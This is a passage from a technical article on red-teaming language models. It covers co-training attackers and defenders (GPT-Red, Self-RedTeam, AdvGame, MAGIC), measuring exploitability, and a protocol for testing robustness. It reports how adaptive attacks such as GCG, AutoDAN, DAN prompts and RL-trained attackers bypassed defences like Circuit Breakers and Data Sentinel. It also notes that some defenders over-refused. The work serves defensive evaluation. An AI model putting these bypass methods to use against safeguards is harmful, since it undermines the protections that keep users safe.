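In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to one class of strategies. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more likely to repeat one strategy, and they worked mainly against the model they had trained on. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast between fixed and learning opponents in Self-RedTeam.

Adding defenders encourages varied attacks only if the attacker can tell the defenders apart. Suppose there are nine defenders and one general attack that works on each of them 30% of the time. Each defender also has its own weakness, which a specialised attack exploits 60% of the time, but that attack always fails against the other eight. An attacker that can't identify the defender it faces succeeds 30% of the time with the general attack and less than 7% of the time with any specialised one, so it does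 best using only the general attack. If it can test drafts first, it can identify the defender and choose the matching attack, which raises its success rate to 60% and makes it worth keeping all nine specialised attacks.

OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and then tried the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect each opponent and adapt to it, which fits the example.

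However, an attack that works on a weak model may fail to transfer to a stronger one simply because the stronger model resists more attacks in general. Pairs of defenders that each resist attacks that work on the other would be better evidence of specialisation. The defenders were also frozen, so the experiment shows the effect of varied opponents but not whether training would converge if the defenders were learning too.

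### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the attacker generated prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, the publicly released model, after it had finished its own training. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders in this loop. OpenAI mixed these attacks with a wide range of other safety and capability tasks. For one evaluation, the researchers ranked a collection of attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

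GPT-5.6 is therefore more like a response to a given attacker than half of a converged pair. It rarely fails against GPT-Red's attacks, so the response was effective, but an equilibrium would also require that no other attacker could do much better than GPT-Red against it.

Even a perfect attacker would not guarantee this if it were frozen. Against the equilibrium attacker of the two-style game, harm is 35% whichever guard the defender chooses, so a defender trained against a frozen copy of that attacker gets zero gradient. A defender that starts out guarding only against role-play will keep doing so, which is a best response to the frozen attacker but can be exploited by a new one. The defender is pushed towards the even split only if the attacker keeps adjusting.

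The problem is smaller if one model can resist both attack styles at once, since training on both then improves its protection against each. GPT-5.6 may be closer to this case, because ignoring instructions from untrusted sources could work against many kinds of injection.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on GPT-5.6 during training. If it could, then even with fixed weights it could still have changed its attacks as GPT-5.6 improved, much like the fast attacker in the earlier games. A stored set of attacks can't adapt this way. OpenAI's researchers write of including "a set of prompt injection attacks", which suggests the attacks were stored.

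Over several releases, the two sides do take turns training. OpenAI used attacks from precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the researchers, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against models from this series, and its attacks were used to train GPT-5.6. The attacker's training resembles fictitious play because each new attacker faces a collection of past defenders. The defender's training resembles it only if OpenAI also keeps attacks from older attackers in the training data. Otherwise, each new model responds mainly to the latest attacker and could lose protection against earlier ones.

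## Testing a trained pair with opponents it has not met

Measured harm can be low because the defender is strong or because the attacker is weak. To tell which, a developer can hold one model fixed and ask how much the other would gain by switching to a best response:

attacker's gain = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)

defender's gain = f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

These are the two players' exploitabilities, which add up to the duality gap.

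In the earlier table of two attack styles, role-play causes harm 10% of the time and ciphers 70% if the defender guards against role-play. If it guards against ciphers, the rates are 50% for role-play and 10% for ciphers. Suppose training ends with a defender that uses each guard half the time and an attacker that uses role-play 80% of the time and ciphers the other 20%. Role-play then succeeds 30% of the time and ciphers 40%, so measured harm is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32%. The attacker could raise harm to 40% by switching entirely to ciphers, a gain of 8 points. The defender could lower it to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22% by guarding only against role-play, a gain of 10 points. The duality gap is the sum of these two gains, 18 points.

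Measured harm is 2 points below the equilibrium value of 34%, so this pair would look slightly better than an equilibrium on a training plot, but the 40% is the figure that matters after release.

### Why testing gives only a lower bound

The table has only two attack styles to check, but nobody can check every prompt that a language model might write. A developer can instead freeze one model and train the other against it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for large games such as poker and Go. A trained attacker can do at most as much harm as the best possible one, so the estimated gain is never too high, apart from sampling noise and judging errors. If the new attacker in the example reached only 38% harm and a new defender reduced harm only to 25%, the estimated gap would be 13 points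 instead of 18.

The shortfall can be large even in games with known answers. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network that found 86% of the exact exploitability of a random player in Leduc poker. In a much larger poker game, the network found 69% against a player that always calls, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule found 99%. Against a random player in that game, the network found 99% and the older method found 65%. A developer should therefore try several kinds of attacker and keep the highest result.

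Testing against a strong opponent also doesn't replace testing against one trained to exploit the particular player. One trained Leduc poker agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium strategy, but about 2.2 per game to an opponent trained to exploit it. General-purpose jailbreak methods may likewise reveal only part of a defender's weakness.

Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. Similarly, a language model that a single rare prompt can break is as exploitable as one that any prompt can break. Plotting harm against the attacker's budget is therefore more informative than reporting one number.

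The pair can be trained on such an estimate directly. *ApproxED* (2023) does this with learned best responses, and it outperformed earlier methods on small games with continuous strategies. With language models, the pair might learn to resist the particular attackers used for the estimate, which would make the estimate fall further below the true value.

### A protocol for language models

A reasonable test of a finished pair would go as follows:

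1. Freeze the defender. Set aside requests that neither model has trained on, and fix the judge, the number of attempts per request and the kinds of text that attackers may use.
2. Continue training the existing attacker against the frozen defender. This is a local test.
3. Train new attackers from several starting points, such as an untrained model, a model fine-tuned on known jailbreaks and an attacker from another project. Keep doubling the budget, and record the harm each time. This is a global test.
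4. Freeze the original attacker, and run both tests with defenders.
5. Measure the best models again on the requests set aside in step 1, and have people check the successful attacks.

Step 5 matters because the best of many noisy results is usually too high. If ten attackers each have a true success rate of 10% and each is tested on 320 requests, the highest measured rate will be about 12.6% on average.

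The local test would expose the spurious point in the second quadratic game, but it can miss an attack style that the attacker has almost stopped using. In the earlier example where ciphers had fallen to 0.1% of attacks, 500 more steps barely raised that share. A new attacker that starts with an even mix would cause 35% harm immediately, compared with about 10% for the old one, and would reach 90% ciphers in about 130 steps.

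New attackers can also fail to learn if none of their first attacks succeed, but rewards for things other than success can help them start. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one attacker from a reasoning model that never succeeded against GPT-4.1 on a set of held-out requests. They scored its prompts and reasoning as well as its success, and after training it succeeded on 79% of those requests. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. A Llama model modified this way succeeded on only 14% of the same requests.

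The defender's half of the test is harder to interpret. If a new defender does better against the frozen attacker, the pair is not at a Nash equilibrium, but the old defender may still be the right one to release. In the first quadratic game, moving away from x = 0 lowers harm against the frozen attacker but raises it once the attacker adapts. To find out which defender is better to release, the developer has to train a new attacker against each and compare the worst harm each one allows.

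### What the published tests cover

None of the five systems' papers reports this full protocol. Most of their tests use stored prompts, or search methods that look for a prompt that works against the frozen defender, one request at a time. The table shows what each opponent could do. Judges, requests and numbers of attempts differ, so the table does not rank the defenders.

| Defender | Opponent | Did it adapt to this defender? | Attack success |
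|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 7B | PAIR | Yes, for each request | 18.5% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 7B | AutoDAN | Yes, for each request | 33.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 7B | X-Teaming | Yes, during the conversation | 80% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | Its own attacker | Yes, during joint training | 11.3% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | PAIR | Yes, for each request | 7.2% |
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | TAP | Yes, for each request | 10.0% |
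| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | GCG | Yes, using the defender's weights | 25.3% |
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | PAIR | Yes, for each request | 25.3% |
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | AutoDAN | Yes, for each request | 24.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | DAN prompts | No | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Held-out attacks and domains | Apparently not | 11% to 50% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, held-out exercise | Yes, by testing drafts | Below 4% |

**Self-RedTeam.** PAIR and AutoDAN both write readable prompts. The defender's own attacker almost never succeeded by the end of training, so the PAIR and AutoDAN results suggest that an attacker could raise its success rate by roughly 20 to 30 points by changing its approach. This figure is rough because the requests differ from those in training and the search methods get several tries. Liu and colleagues found that training lowered the success rate of all three methods on each of three Qwen models.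 For the 7B model, X-Teaming's rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of 4 of the 50 requests tested, which could be chance. X-Teaming also attacks over several turns, whereas Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

In AdvGame, PAIR and TAP did no better against the Qwen defender than the attacker trained with it, as we would expect near an equilibrium. This evidence is limited because neither method learns from one request to the next, and AdvGame's attacker had ten attempts per request. On Llama, TAP's success rate was 12.8% and that of AdvGame's attacker was 9.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

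GCG did much better, but it produces unreadable text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately limit AdvGame to natural language. They suggest filtering out improbable text separately. The 25.3% is therefore weak evidence of whether training reached an equilibrium of AdvGame's own game, but it matters to anyone who releases the weights without such a filter.

AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 41% of requests against the Qwen version of Self-RedTeam's defender, even though it had never trained against that defender.

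Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC against search methods with small budgets. PAIR and TAP had three rounds of revision. GCG had 50 steps with 128 candidates each, about a fortieth of its original budget of 500 steps with 512 queries each. GCG's 11% success rate against MAGIC therefore doesn't show that MAGIC resists GCG better than AdvGame does.

AutoDAN-Turbo was the most successful method against both MAGIC's Qwen 7B defender and Self-RedTeam's, where it succeeded 67% of the time. It applies what it learns from one request to later ones, so it is the closest of these methods to an attacker trained against the finished defender. However, plain AutoDAN did better against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

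Attacks also succeed much more often when the attacker can make several attempts. In Wen and colleagues' multi-turn test, 43% of X-Teaming's individual strategies worked against MAGIC, but at least one of ten strategies worked for 85% of requests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their AdvGRPO defenders only on stored prompts. The defenders in the October revision answer 89% to 96% of disguised harmless requests, up from about 70% in the June version, but DAN prompts succeed against them 24% to 26% of the time, up from 4% to 7%. The June defenders may therefore have resisted DAN prompts largely because they refused too much. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the weakness to DAN.

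OpenAI's researchers kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training. According to the paper *GPT-Red*, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. In a separate exercise based on a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 before attacking, and succeeded less than 4% of the time. It did worse with this extra freedom than the stored attacks did in the earlier tests, probably because those included attacks chosen for their strength and the tasks were different.

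The 4% is an average over attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded 4% of the time, ten attempts per scenario would break about a third of the scenarios.

GPT-Red is also not a new opponent, since its attacks were part of GPT-5.6's training, and GPT-Red's weights did not change during the exercise. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the same competition (the one recorded success was a grading error), but people had written those attacks for other models. A stronger test would continue training GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6. OpenAI could get much of the same information by running its next attacker against a saved copy of GPT-5.6.

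### One defender, three papers

Three groups ran PAIR against Self-RedTeam's Qwen 7B defender:

| Source | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

The reported success rate after training varies by a factor of two, and the reduction relative to the untrained model in each paper varies just as much. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while Liu and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier. The attack settings also differ, and the checkpoint that Liu and colleagues tested may not be the one they released.

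Judges can agree about an untrained model and still disagree about a trained one. Wen and colleagues tested plain HarmBench requests with two judges:

| Model | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The choice of judge changes MAGIC's measured failure rate by a factor of seven, which is more than most of the differences between competing defenders. MAGIC trained with Qwen3Guard as its judge and may have learned to score well with that judge in particular, but Self-RedTeam's main version trained with a different classifier, WildGuard, and shows a similar gap. Wen and colleagues think GPT-4o is the more rigorous judge because its scale is finer.

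### Attackers trained against the defence

Wen, Paulus and their colleagues tested Self-RedTeam, but their groups had competing systems. The most thorough independent study of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), covers other defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using large budgets and adapting their attacks to each defence. Attack success against most of the 12 had originally been reported as close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

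One attacker was a language model trained with GRPO against the frozen defence, as in step 3 of the protocol. It succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains on attacks. MetaSecAlign, another such defence, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a stored set of prompt injections, but a search adapted to it reached 96%. Even these attackers fell short of a best response. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the more than 500 people in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

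These rates don't carry over directly to co-trained defenders, and none of the five systems was among the 12. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, training on precomputed attacks failed against adaptive attackers, while training that searched for new attacks as it went gave real robustness, though only to the kinds of attack it searched for. This favours co-training, which also generates new attacks as it goes, but its attacker may cover only a small part of the attacks people can write.

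The closest case among the 12 is Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector. Its developers fine-tuned it with a min-max objective to prepare it for adaptive attackers, and it missed almost no attacks in the original tests. Nasr and colleagues later trained an attacker against it and bypassed it in every case they tried.
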